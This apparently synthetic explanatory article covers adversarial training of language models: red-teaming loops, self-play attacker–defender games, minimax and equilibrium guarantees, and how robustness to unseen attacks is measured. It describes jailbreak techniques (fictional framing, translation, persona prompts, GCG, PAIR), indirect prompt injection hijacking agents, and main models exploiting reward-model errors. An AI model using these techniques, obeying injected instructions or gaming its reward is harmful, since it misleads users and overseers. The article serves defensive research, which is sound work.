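# Adversarial training against an attacker: minimax methods for aligning AI models, and whether the robustness carries over to unseen attacks

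## What it means to train a model against an attacker

Adversarial training is a way to make an AI model more dependable by finding inputs that make it misbehave and training it to behave well on them. The attacker looks for these inputs, and the defender is the model they target. The attacker can be a person or a search program, but in much recent work it is a second AI model that learns from its successes while the defender learns from its own failures. Developers apply the method to chat assistants, the filters around them, the models that grade answers during training, and agents that read web pages and run commands on a user's behalf.

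Suppose someone asks a chat model for an email that will trick strangers into sending $10,000. The model refuses because its developer trained it to. The person then asks for a short story about a con artist that includes the full text of the con artist's email, and the model writes both. The developer adds the story request to the training data, paired with a response that leaves the email out, and trains the model further. The story request no longer produces the email. The model may still write it if the person asks for a stage play or asks in Welsh, depending on what it learned from the example.

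Meta did much the same with Llama 2, an openly released chat model. The company's technical report, *Llama 2* (2023), describes how more than 350 people tried to break early versions. One of them found that asking for a song, story or poem reliably got the model to produce content it otherwise withheld. Another had most success hiding requests in positive, empowering language. Meta used the data from these sessions for further training, then ran more sessions. On the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, successful attacks fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour.

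Fictional framing can still get some newer models to comply with harmful requests. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) takes harmful requests that a model refuses when they are stated plainly, wraps each in a persona and a scenario, and compares the cases where the model then complies with those where it still refuses.

### The loop of attack, judgement and update

Red teaming, a term AI developers took from computer security, means attacking one's own system to find its weak points. In adversarial training, developers also train the model on the attacks they find.

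*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully automatic version, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender under different instructions. Each round starts from a seed request, such as one for a program that deletes government files. The attacker rewrites the seed so that its purpose is harder to spot. The defender sees only the rewritten request and replies. Another trained model acts as the judge and decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal. These verdicts determine the rewards. The attacker earns a reward when the defender fails, and the defender earns one when it handles the request correctly. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward, adjusts the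 model in both roles before the next round.

In the older, slower form of the loop, a developer collects attacks against a fixed model, retrains the model on them, and starts collecting again. Liu and colleagues object that the attacker here practises on a model that will soon be out of date, while the defender always lags behind the attacker. Meta's work on Llama 2 followed this slower pattern, and it plainly helped, so the case for the faster loop depends on whether it helps more.

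The attacker can be a person, a search procedure or a language model. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) used people as attackers and released 38,961 of the attacks. A search procedure can repeatedly alter a string of characters, keeping the changes that make an answer beginning with "Sure" more likely. The resulting strings often look like gibberish, whereas a language model writes requests that a person might type.

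The judge can be a panel of human raters, a large language model, or a few lines of code. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a function that checks whether a reply contains a US social security number. The choice of judge matters because the defender gets no correction for a failure that the judge misses. Perez and colleagues point out that a classifier for hate speech will not detect misinformation.

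The update can be ordinary fine-tuning on examples of good replies, or reinforcement learning on the judge's verdicts.

### What can play the defender

The most familiar defender is the chat model, which fails when it helps with something harmful, such as the con artist's email. Most AI products also contain other trained parts, and each can fail in its own way.

A safety classifier is a model, often a small one, that reads the user's message or the main model's reply and decides whether to block it. Developers add classifiers as a second line of defence, but the US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, warns that attackers can target classifiers too, and that a classifier may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards. Such shared failures reduce the protection that the classifier adds.

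A reward model grades answers during training, and the main model learns to produce answers that earn high grades. Meta used two reward models for Llama 2, one for safety and one for helpfulness. A reward model fails when it gives a bad answer a high score. The main model can end up exploiting such mistakes without any outside attacker, because its training is a search for high-scoring answers.

An agent is a model that takes actions towards a goal, such as searching the web, editing files or sending messages. It fails if someone other than its user hijacks it, for example by getting it to post a password to a stranger's server when the user asked it to summarise some documents. It also fails if it does nothing, because the user still wants the summary. Training therefore has to reward both ignoring the hijacker and finishing the original task.

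### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and threat models

Two kinds of attack recur throughout this field, and they differ in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt designed to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse. Any victims are usually third parties. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. NIST traces this weakness to the way a language model receives its instructions and data in the same stream of text. Web developers met a similar flaw decades ago in SQL injection, where text typed into a form ran as a database command.

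The terminology is not quite settled. NIST calls the planted kind *indirect* prompt injection and uses *direct* prompt injection for attacks in which a user types instructions meant to override those of the application's developer.

A claim that a defender is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, what they may see, and how much computing time and how many tries they have. Someone chatting with a commercial assistant can change only their own messages and see only the replies, which NIST calls black-box access. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights (the numbers that training sets), and can calculate which change to a prompt will do the most damage. For a prompt injection, the threat model must also specify which documents the attacker can reach. OpenAI's attacker model GPT-Red, for example, may alter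 one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files and may query the defender a limited number of times (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026).

If the limits on the attacker are too loose, it wins by tampering with things that no real outsider could touch, and the defender learns nothing useful from losing. Limits that are too tight leave the defender unprepared for real attacks. Training on hostile prompts also cannot address some threats, such as someone with the model's weights fine-tuning away its refusals.

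### Attack success and over-refusal

Researchers usually score a defender by the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is normally the share of harmful goals the attacker reached, rather than the share of attempts that succeeded, and that researchers differ over how many tries each goal gets. If a request draws a harmful answer with probability $p$ on one try, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $K$ independent tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. One published attack drew 392 answers per request. With that many tries, a request that has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer on each try has a 98% chance of drawing at least one.

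Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 160 supposedly harmful requests, fifty times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up and no jailbreak. The judge found at least one success for 83% of the requests. The figure is high partly because many of the requests were innocuous (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps). But it still means that two attack success rates are comparable only if the attackers had the same number of tries.

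The judge's errors can also distort the comparison. In a worked example from the same researchers, a judge that is right 80% of the time measures success rates of 60% for one system and 46% for another, though the true rate for both is 50%.

A low attack success rate can also come from refusing too much. A chat model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak, including ones not yet invented, but is useless. A milder and more common problem is over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Meta tested Llama 2 on 210 such requests, including one for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", which is a sweet. Wrongful refusals became more frequent as Meta mixed more safety data into training. They stayed rare on ordinary requests, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on the borderline set, where a word such as "bomb" could be enough to trigger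 one.

Training can discourage the defender from refusing harmless requests. Liu and colleagues give their attacker harmless seeds as well as harmful ones. The attacker rewrites a request for a program that reads *public* government files, for example, so that it looks harmful, and the defender loses points for refusing it. Evaluations increasingly report both resistance to attacks and compliance with harmless requests. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) gives attack success on four sets of hostile prompts, along with the rate at which the same defenders comply with harmless prompts that look dangerous. Without the compliance rate, a reader cannot tell whether a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones or simply refuses anything that looks dangerous.

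### Where the idea came from

The idea began with image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it answer wrongly. They found one for every picture they tried, typically so faint that a person could hardly see it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that recognises a panda but may give a different answer for a second picture that looks identical. Szegedy and colleagues also tried mixing a constantly renewed pool of altered examples into training, but each example took a lot of computation to produce. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced a method that needed much less. It works out which direction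 of change in each pixel raises the network's error, then shifts all the pixels by the same small amount in those directions. A network that read handwritten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong. After training on attacks that were continually regenerated against the network's current state, it got 17.9% wrong. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error at 86% or higher, so the benefit came from seeking out inputs that raised the error, not from variety alone. The paper described the procedure as learning to play an adversarial game. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used one language model to attack another. The attacker wrote half a million questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies as offensive. They suggested that later work could train the two models jointly.

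### Why unseen attacks are the hard part

The digit network was tested against the same kind of attack it was trained on. That was a reasonable place to start because the rules for altering images were clear. The attacker could make any change that kept each pixel within a set amount of its original value. Nobody has defined a comparable limit on what a person can type.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) searched logs of real chatbot conversations for attack tactics that users had come up with. Some users buried the request in a complicated narrative or surrounded it with irrelevant detail. Others gave the model a compliant personality, claimed a noble purpose, or dictated the format of the answer. Tactics can also be combined, and twenty of them make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Training can cover only a finite sample of the possible attacks, and Perez and colleagues note that the attacker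 needs only one success, while the defender has to withstand every attempt.

Safety training is likely to leave gaps because a language model learns its abilities from an enormous body of text and its refusals from a much smaller set of examples. NIST describes a class of jailbreaks that exploit this difference by putting a request in a form the model understands but its safety training never covered, such as Morse code, Pig Latin or a less common language. Every new ability may open another such gap. Wallace and colleagues argue that the problem gets harder as models take on more kinds of work, and that models trained on limited collections of attacks quickly overfit to the patterns in them and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

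Meta's figures for Llama 2 show how hard progress is to interpret. On average, each new version resisted 90% of the prompts that had broken earlier ones, but people attacking the 7-billion-parameter model with new prompts still succeeded about once every two and a quarter hours. The second figure is better evidence because it comes from new attempts, but it does not separate new techniques from rewordings of old ones, and it depends on who was attacking and how hard they tried. NIST cautions that evaluations in general may underestimate what someone with more time, resources or luck could find.

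After training on the request for a story with a con artist's email, the model may have learned to leave out working scam emails whatever the setting, or it may have learned to be wary of stories about con artists. Either lesson would defeat the attack used in training, but only the first would also defeat a different kind of attack that seeks such an email without asking for a story.

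## The minimax objective and what an equilibrium guarantees

Clear limits on how an attacker may alter a picture make it possible to write down exactly what a defender should achieve. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

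Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for a picture and $y$ for its correct label. The loss $L$ rises as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ from the set $S$ of allowed changes. In this formula, called the minimax objective, the inner maximum is the largest loss the attacker can cause on a picture with an allowed change. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages these losses over all pictures, and the defender looks for the weights that make the average as small as possible. Ordinary training minimises the same average without the inner maximum.

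If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no change in $S$ fools the network, including changes that nobody has thought of. This makes the formula attractive, but the lowest achievable loss may not be close to zero. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong attacker assigned every picture the same label, much as a chat model might learn to refuse every request.

### Searching for the worst input

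Suppose a model has two inputs and weights $(2,-1)$, so it doubles the first input, subtracts the second, and predicts the label $+1$ if the result is positive. For the input $(1,1)$ with correct label $+1$, the result is $2-1=1$. The margin $m$, which is how far the result is on the correct side of zero, is therefore 1, and the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, is about 0.31.

Now suppose the attacker can move each coordinate by up to 0.2. Lowering the first coordinate reduces the margin because its weight is positive, and raising the second reduces it because its weight is negative. The worst input is therefore $(0.8,\,1.2)$, where the margin falls to $1.6-1.2=0.4$ and the loss rises to about 0.51. The margin drops by 0.6, which is 0.2 times the total size of the weights, 3. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues,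 2022) uses the general rule that, for a linear model, the worst change depends on the weights and is the same for every input with a given label.

Deep networks have no such rule, so the attacker has to search. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which repeats the step

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

This repeats the single step of Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 method with a smaller step size $\alpha$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction that raises the loss. After each step, the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has gone too far back to the edge of the allowed range. In the two-input example with $\alpha=0.05$, four steps lead to $(0.8,\,1.2)$. A fifth step leads to $(0.75,\,1.25)$, which the projection returns to $(0.8,\,1.2)$. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps for handwritten digits and 7 for colour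 photographs.

Such a search can stop at a local peak and miss a higher one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this mattered by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The peaks lay far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out isolated higher peaks. The largest loss found is only a lower limit on the worst loss, so it does not provide a guarantee, which requires an upper limit.

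### Why train on the worst input

Once the attacker has found a bad input, the defender trains on it as if it were an ordinary example. It is not obvious that this lowers the worst-case loss, because changing the weights can also change which input is worst. The usual justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in 1967. Write $g(\theta,\delta)$ for the loss under the change $\delta$, and $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta} g(\theta,\delta)$ for the worst-case loss. If $g$ is smooth in the weights and a single change $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

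$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*).$$

The defender can hold the attacker's input fixed while computing its update, because for a very small change in the weights, any shift in the worst input has a negligible effect on the loss. In the two-input example, one update of size 1 on the worst input changes the weights from $(2,-1)$ to about $(2.32,-0.52)$ and raises the worst-case margin from 0.4 to 1.23. The sum of the weights' absolute values falls from 3 to 2.84, so the attacker can now remove 0.57 from the margin, down from 0.6.

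The theorem guarantees less when several inputs tie as the worst. Mądry and colleagues claimed that training on any one of them would still lower the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the update raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate, even though the attacker has found an input that maximizes the loss.

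A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose attacks A and B cause the same loss and the defender has two weights, $u$ and $v$. Near the current weights, the loss from A varies as $u+v$ and the loss from B as $-2u+v$. Training on A alone lowers both weights by the same amount $s$. The loss from A falls by $2s$, but the loss from B rises by $s$, so the worst-case loss also rises by $s$. Lowering $v$ alone would have reduced both losses.

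Latorre and colleagues proposed a method for finding such a direction. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the method collects several bad inputs and looks for the best weighted mixture of their gradients. Here the right mixture is two parts A to one part B, which leaves $u$ unchanged and lowers $v$. On photographs, the method gained robustness faster than the standard one early in training. But the standard method did better on networks with two widely used components, ReLU and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues said current theory could not explain this result. Exact ties may be rare, but a near-tie can cause the same trouble when the step is large enough for B to overtake A, which is a reason to train on several strong attacks at once.

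If the attacker has not found a worst input, the theorem gives no assurance about the update. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) has a one-dimensional example in which an input that is not the worst produces a gradient of zero, so training stops. Mądry and colleagues partly addressed this problem by applying the theorem to a smaller set of changes, within which the input the attacker found is the worst. The defender then makes progress against the attacks in the smaller set, but the argument does not cover the rest of $S$.

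Training with an inexact search often works in practice. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to such a search, but networks trained this way still resist attacks, at least of the type they were trained on.

### An equilibrium between two language models

With language models, the attacker's options are prompts, and a second model replaces the gradient search. Liu and colleagues, whose self-play system the previous section described, state the idealised version of their game as

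$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(a,d)\big].$$

The attacker's policy $\pi_A$ gives a probability to each prompt $a$, and the defender's policy $\pi_D$ gives a probability to each reply $d$ to that prompt. The judge's reward $r$ is $-1$ for an unsafe reply and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. A plain refusal scores 0, since it is safe but unhelpful. The defender is trained to raise the average reward and the attacker to lower it.

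A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. Liu and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every possible prompt is safe.

1. The defender could always refuse, which would earn 0 whatever the attacker sent. At an equilibrium no change of policy would earn it more, so its average reward there, the value of the game, must be at least 0.
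2. Suppose some prompt drew an average reward below 0. The attacker could send that prompt every time and push the average below the value of the game. But at an equilibrium the attacker cannot gain by switching, so no such prompt exists.

The second step covers prompts that the attacker never sends, because the attacker could switch to any of them.

Real training reaches an equilibrium only approximately, if at all. Suppose neither player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies. The defender could earn 0 by refusing, so its current average is at least $-\varepsilon$. The attacker could lower that average by at most another $\varepsilon$ by switching to the worst prompt. Every prompt therefore has an average reward of at least $-2\varepsilon$, or $-0.1$ if $\varepsilon$ is 0.05.

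How much safety that floor guarantees depends on the rewards for safe replies. If every safe reply to a prompt is a refusal worth 0, an average of $-0.1$ means 10% of the replies are unsafe. If the safe replies are excellent and worth 1, the same average allows 55% to be unsafe, because the good replies offset the bad. Even at an exact equilibrium, a model could reply unsafely to a prompt half the time and still meet the condition if its other replies were excellent, since the average reward would be 0.

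In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) object that Liu and colleagues have therefore proved safety only on average. They use a stricter notion, the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give the best possible reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. A defender that sometimes gave an unsafe reply could then do better by refusing, so every reply it might give must be safe. But this result assumes that the defender satisfies the stricter condition. Training adjusts a defender on the prompts it receives, and nothing in the game ensures that its replies to other prompts are the best possible. Wen and colleagues accept that computing such an equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, and only approximate it.

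### What the theorem assumes

The theorem guarantees safety only as measured by the judge's scores. If the judge mistakes a working poison recipe for a harmless cooking tip, the reply counts as safe and the proof still holds. Training the defender better cannot remove this kind of error, because the defender may already be optimal under the judge's scores.

The proof also depends on how the rewards are set. Liu and colleagues penalise the defender for refusing a harmless request, so a refusal does not always earn 0. Their reward adds a term for whether the reply is harmful to a term for whether the defender was right to refuse or comply. The proof still holds if the harm term is larger, because every safe reply then scores above zero and every unsafe one below. Wen and colleagues use similar terms, with the harm term set at 1.0 and the refusal term at 0.5.

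The guarantee also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues state explicitly that the theorem does not ensure this. Developers cannot easily tell how close training is to an equilibrium. If the attacker stops finding successful prompts, the defender may be near one, or the attacker may be missing prompts that would still work.

The proof also requires an attacker that can send any prompt, but the attackers in these systems are much more restricted. Liu and colleagues reward theirs for preserving the intent of the seed request and for following a set format, and they interpret these extra rewards as limits on which policies each player may use. The safety guarantee then covers only attackers within those limits. Liu and colleagues say the proof otherwise carries over unchanged, but one of their limits forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, which rules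 out the always-refusing defender in the first step. The proof would need a different defender there, such as one that answers every harmless request safely and refuses the rest.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, deliberately restrict their attacker to readable language. They penalise it for drifting from the text an ordinary model would write, which makes the search easier, and leave gibberish to other defences. Even without this penalty, a language model gives most possible prompts a probability so close to zero that it will never produce them in training. The defender therefore never trains on those prompts, although the theorem assumes the attacker can use them.

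### Zero-sum and non-zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game the players' rewards add up to zero, so anything that hurts the defender benefits the attacker equally. The second step of the proof relies on this when it assumes that the attacker would switch to any prompt on which the defender does badly. The zero-sum property also guarantees that a defender playing its equilibrium policy gets at least the value of the game against every attacker the game allows, including one that plays badly or has other aims.

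Paulus and colleagues argue that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's task too easy. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker can win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal of a harmful request. They predict that such a game will not come close to its equilibrium in practice, and that the resulting defender will not be robust.

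Their attacker earns a reward when the defender gives the wrong kind of reply. If the original request is harmful, the attacker tries to get the defender to comply. If the request is harmless, it tries to get a deflection, a safe reply on a related subject. A rewrite that changes the meaning of the request ranks below one that keeps it. Gibberish now counts as a failure for both players, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

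Training gives this attacker little reward for finding prompts that produce gibberish, so an equilibrium may leave them in place. That is probably a good tradeoff, because gibberish rarely hurts anyone. But an equilibrium may also leave in place other failures that the attacker's reward omits, and some of those could be serious.

Paulus and colleagues also show that their game has exactly one equilibrium, if the defender can adjust its replies to each prompt independently. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so improving one reply can spoil another. Their proof relies on a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and that penalty rules out perfect safety. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $R$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

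$$\pi^*(d\mid a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(d\mid a)\,e^{R(a,d)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the value they used, each one-point drop in a reply's score divides its odds relative to other replies by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Any unsafe reply that the reference model might give still keeps some probability. Liu and colleagues use a similar penalty in training, but their theorem does not include it.

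*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) reaches a non-zero-sum game for image classifiers from the opposite direction, by trying to restore a guarantee. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but the standard attacker maximises a smooth loss because that is easier to search. The change that maximises the loss may not cause an error, even when another change would. Suppose a network chooses among three labels, and one change to the picture gives the correct label a probability of 0.34 and the others 0.33 each. Another change gives the correct label 0.45 and a wrong one 0.50. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, which is 1.08 for the first change and 0.80 for the second. An attacker maximising the loss therefore chooses the first change, and the network still answers correctly,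 although the second would have made it answer wrongly.

Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximise the highest-scoring wrong label's lead over the correct one, which would select the second change. The defender still minimises the smooth loss on the input the attacker finds. If any allowed change can fool the network, a perfect search for the largest lead will find one. So giving the attacker and defender separate rewards can strengthen a guarantee as well as weaken it, depending on how closely the attacker's reward matches the failures that matter.

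### Why alternating updates can cycle

Balcan and colleagues show how training can fail to reach an equilibrium that exists. They study a linear classifier and an attacker that take turns making the best response to each other's last move. Some features the classifier uses are weak enough for the attacker to reverse.

Suppose a feature averages 0.1 in one class and $-0.1$ in the other, and the attacker can shift it by up to 0.3. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker pushes the first class's average down to $-0.2$. The classifier retrains on the altered data and makes the weight negative. The attacker then pushes the average up to 0.4, and the weight turns positive again. At the equilibrium the weight is zero, because a feature that the attacker can reverse is not worth using. Balcan and colleagues prove that when there are enough such features and the penalty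 on large weights is strong enough, alternating best responses never converge to this equilibrium. If the classifier instead anticipates the attacker's reply, by including the formula for the worst change in its own objective, it learns to ignore these features.

In a simple jailbreak game, the attacker and defender can keep switching strategies without reaching an equilibrium. Suppose the attacker knows two techniques, A and B, and the defender divides one unit of effort between them. Each attack succeeds with a probability of 1 minus the effort spent on stopping it. If the defender spends everything on A, the attacker switches to B. The defender then moves all its effort to B, and the attacker goes back to A. Each move is the best reply to the last one, but the attacker always has an attack that works. At equilibrium, the attacker uses A and B equally often and the defender spends half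 its effort on each, so each attack succeeds half the time.

Updating both players at once does not necessarily solve the problem. Let $a$ be the share of effort put into A and $p$ the share of the time the attacker uses A, so that the attacker succeeds with probability $p(1-a)+(1-p)a$. If both players follow their gradients simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, they circle the equilibrium and move about 2% further from it with each step. Smaller steps slow this outward drift but do not reverse it.

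Averaging over time can help. In the alternating version, the defender splits its effort evenly between A and B on average, though never at any one moment. Balcan and colleagues cite a general result that, in zero-sum games, the players' average payoffs approach the equilibrium under certain learning rules. They also cite a 2018 proof by Mertikopoulos and colleagues that the players' actual moves can keep cycling under rules of this type. A developer who releases the latest version of a model is releasing the latest move, which may be much worse than the average. Keeping old attacks in the training data should help, because the defender is then penalized for forgetting A while it learns B. Paulus and colleagues smooth their training by generating prompts and replies with versions of the two models whose weights are running averages.

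Large networks also lack the simple structure that makes these small games tractable. *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence* (2020) discusses several gradient methods for games and concludes that none offers insight into global convergence when the losses are non-convex, as most are in machine learning. So an equilibrium may exist even though no known method is sure to reach it.

### Attacks outside the game

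Even a defender that reaches the equilibrium exactly can have no defense against an attack that was not part of the game. Suppose the defender in the jailbreak example splits its effort equally between A and B, which is the best it can do within the game. If someone then invents a third attack, C, that attack succeeds every time because the defender has put no effort into stopping it.

The developer could add C to the training. If the defender then spent a third of its effort on each attack, each would succeed two thirds of the time. The worst-case success rate would fall from 1 to 2/3, but A and B would succeed more often than before, and a fourth attack not included in the training would still succeed every time.

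The example assumes that effort spent on one attack is useless against the others, but in practice it often helps against them too. A model that has learned not to write scam emails as part of a short story may also refuse to write them as part of a stage play. Suppose that a share $t$ of the defender's unit of effort also works against the new attack, C. Then C succeeds with probability $1-t$. If $t$ is 0, training gives no protection against C, and if $t$ is 0.9, C succeeds one time in ten. When $t$ is below one half, C is a better choice for the attacker than either of the attacks the defender trained on.

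Experiments have to measure this share $t$ using attacks that were absent from the defender's training. Neither the minimax objective nor the equilibrium theorem determines it, because both concern only the attacks inside the game, and $t$ depends on what the network learned from those attacks. The share may be high for a new attack that resembles the old ones and close to zero for one that works differently, so a single figure cannot describe a defender.

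## How robustness to unseen attacks is measured

A defender's score against attacks left out of its training depends on how much those attacks differ from the ones in training, how hard the attacker tries, and what the judge counts as a success. These choices can make the same defence look nearly perfect or nearly useless.

### Common attacks and benchmarks

A few published attacks turn up in most studies.

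| Attack | How it works |
|---|---|
| GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) | Uses the model's gradients to build a string, usually gibberish, that makes a refusal less likely when it follows a request |
| AutoDAN | Breeds readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, recombining the most successful ones |
| PAIR | Has a second language model write a jailbreak, read the reply and revise |
| TAP | Extends PAIR by exploring several revisions at once and dropping the weakest |
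| Persuasion prompts | Reword a request with techniques people use on each other, such as appeals to authority |
| Translation | Puts a request into a language that safety training rarely covers, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic |
| Multi-turn attacks | Spread a request over a conversation that starts harmlessly |

GCG needs the model's weights, and AutoDAN needs the probabilities the model gives to possible replies. The others need only the replies.

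Researchers combine these attacks with standard sets of requests. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, such as requests for help with weapons or phishing emails. WildTeaming built WildJailbreak from tactics found in chat logs, and it contains finished jailbreaks along with harmless prompts that resemble them. DAN, short for "do anything now", is a collection of jailbreaks that people shared online, many of which tell the model to play a character without rules. XSTest measures over-refusal with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. AgentDojo tests prompt injection by giving an agent simulated email, chat and travel tools and a user's task, then hiding an attacker's instructions in something a tool returns. The attacks that come with AgentDojo are fixed.

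### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

The weakest test uses new prompts from the same attacker the defender was trained against. A defender that fails has probably memorised its training examples. Even a defender that passes may resist only a few techniques, especially if mode collapse led the attacker to repeat a few tricks in different words.

A somewhat harder test uses new tasks or domains. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 to ignore instructions planted in the data it was given. The training examples were everyday requests, such as one for an omelette recipe with an unrelated question about yoga added to the data. They then tested the model on AgentDojo's office and travel tasks, where the built-in attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the original model. The training therefore carried over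 to a new kind of work, but the test attacks, like those in training, were not adapted to how this model responded.

Holding out a whole attack family from training tests whether a defence can resist an unfamiliar technique. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that rescales selected parts of a model's attention mechanism. After training on plain harmful requests alone, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding human-written jailbreaks and GCG strings to the training data raised this only to 96.6%, with over-refusal at about 10% in both cases. The protection therefore extended to attack families absent from training, but the first score was already so high that the test left little room to show a benefit from training on more families.

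The result also depends on how researchers group attacks into families. TAP resembles PAIR, so for a defender trained on PAIR, TAP would be a much easier test than GCG. OpenAI held out whole scenarios and classes of attack when it evaluated its attacker GPT-Red, as Wallace and colleagues describe. But a held-out family still contains only techniques that somebody has already thought of.

An adaptive attack is harder to resist because the attacker optimises against the finished defender. The attacker proposes a prompt, scores the reply, keeps the most promising attempts and revises them. A successful attack reveals a real weakness in the defender, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker was too weak. In *RAISED* (2026), an attacker trained by reinforcement learning never earned any reward against most of the defences, so it had nothing to learn from, and the researchers declined to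 count those runs as evidence of robustness. The same problem had appeared earlier in image recognition. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them.

A defence can pass an adaptive test convincingly. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defended systems against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in ordinary code that checked replies before the user saw them let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. As a rule of thumb, if $n$ independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is unlikely to be above $3/n$, which here is 0.02%. That limit applies only to attacks like the ones tried.

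The strongest test has traditionally been to offer skilled people time and money to break the defender, since people can invent techniques that no program was set up to find. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

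A model may survive such a contest partly because of who took part. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that in 2024 clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. Attacks on agents now take much more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are able and willing to attempt them. The company's October 2026 contest offered $300,000 in prizes.

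### Why replaying old attacks flatters a new model

Developers often test a new model on prompts that broke earlier ones. This takes little effort and is repeatable, but it favours the new model even if nothing has improved. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on a tenth of all possible jailbreaks, and their failures are unrelated. The prompts that broke the old model will all break it again, but only a tenth of them will break the new one. The new model will look ten times safer, even though a new attacker would succeed equally often against both.

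The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe shows how large this effect can be. They released 95 attacks that had succeeded against a Qwen model but failed against all the closed models, and they may well have chosen them for that reason. Replaying those attacks on the closed models would give a success rate of zero, even though other attacks in the same contest succeeded against every one of those models.

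Developers also train on famous jailbreaks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that jailbreaks built around a fixed persona did worse against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 than the same kind of request with no jailbreak, probably because safety training had made the models more likely to refuse prompts containing those personas.

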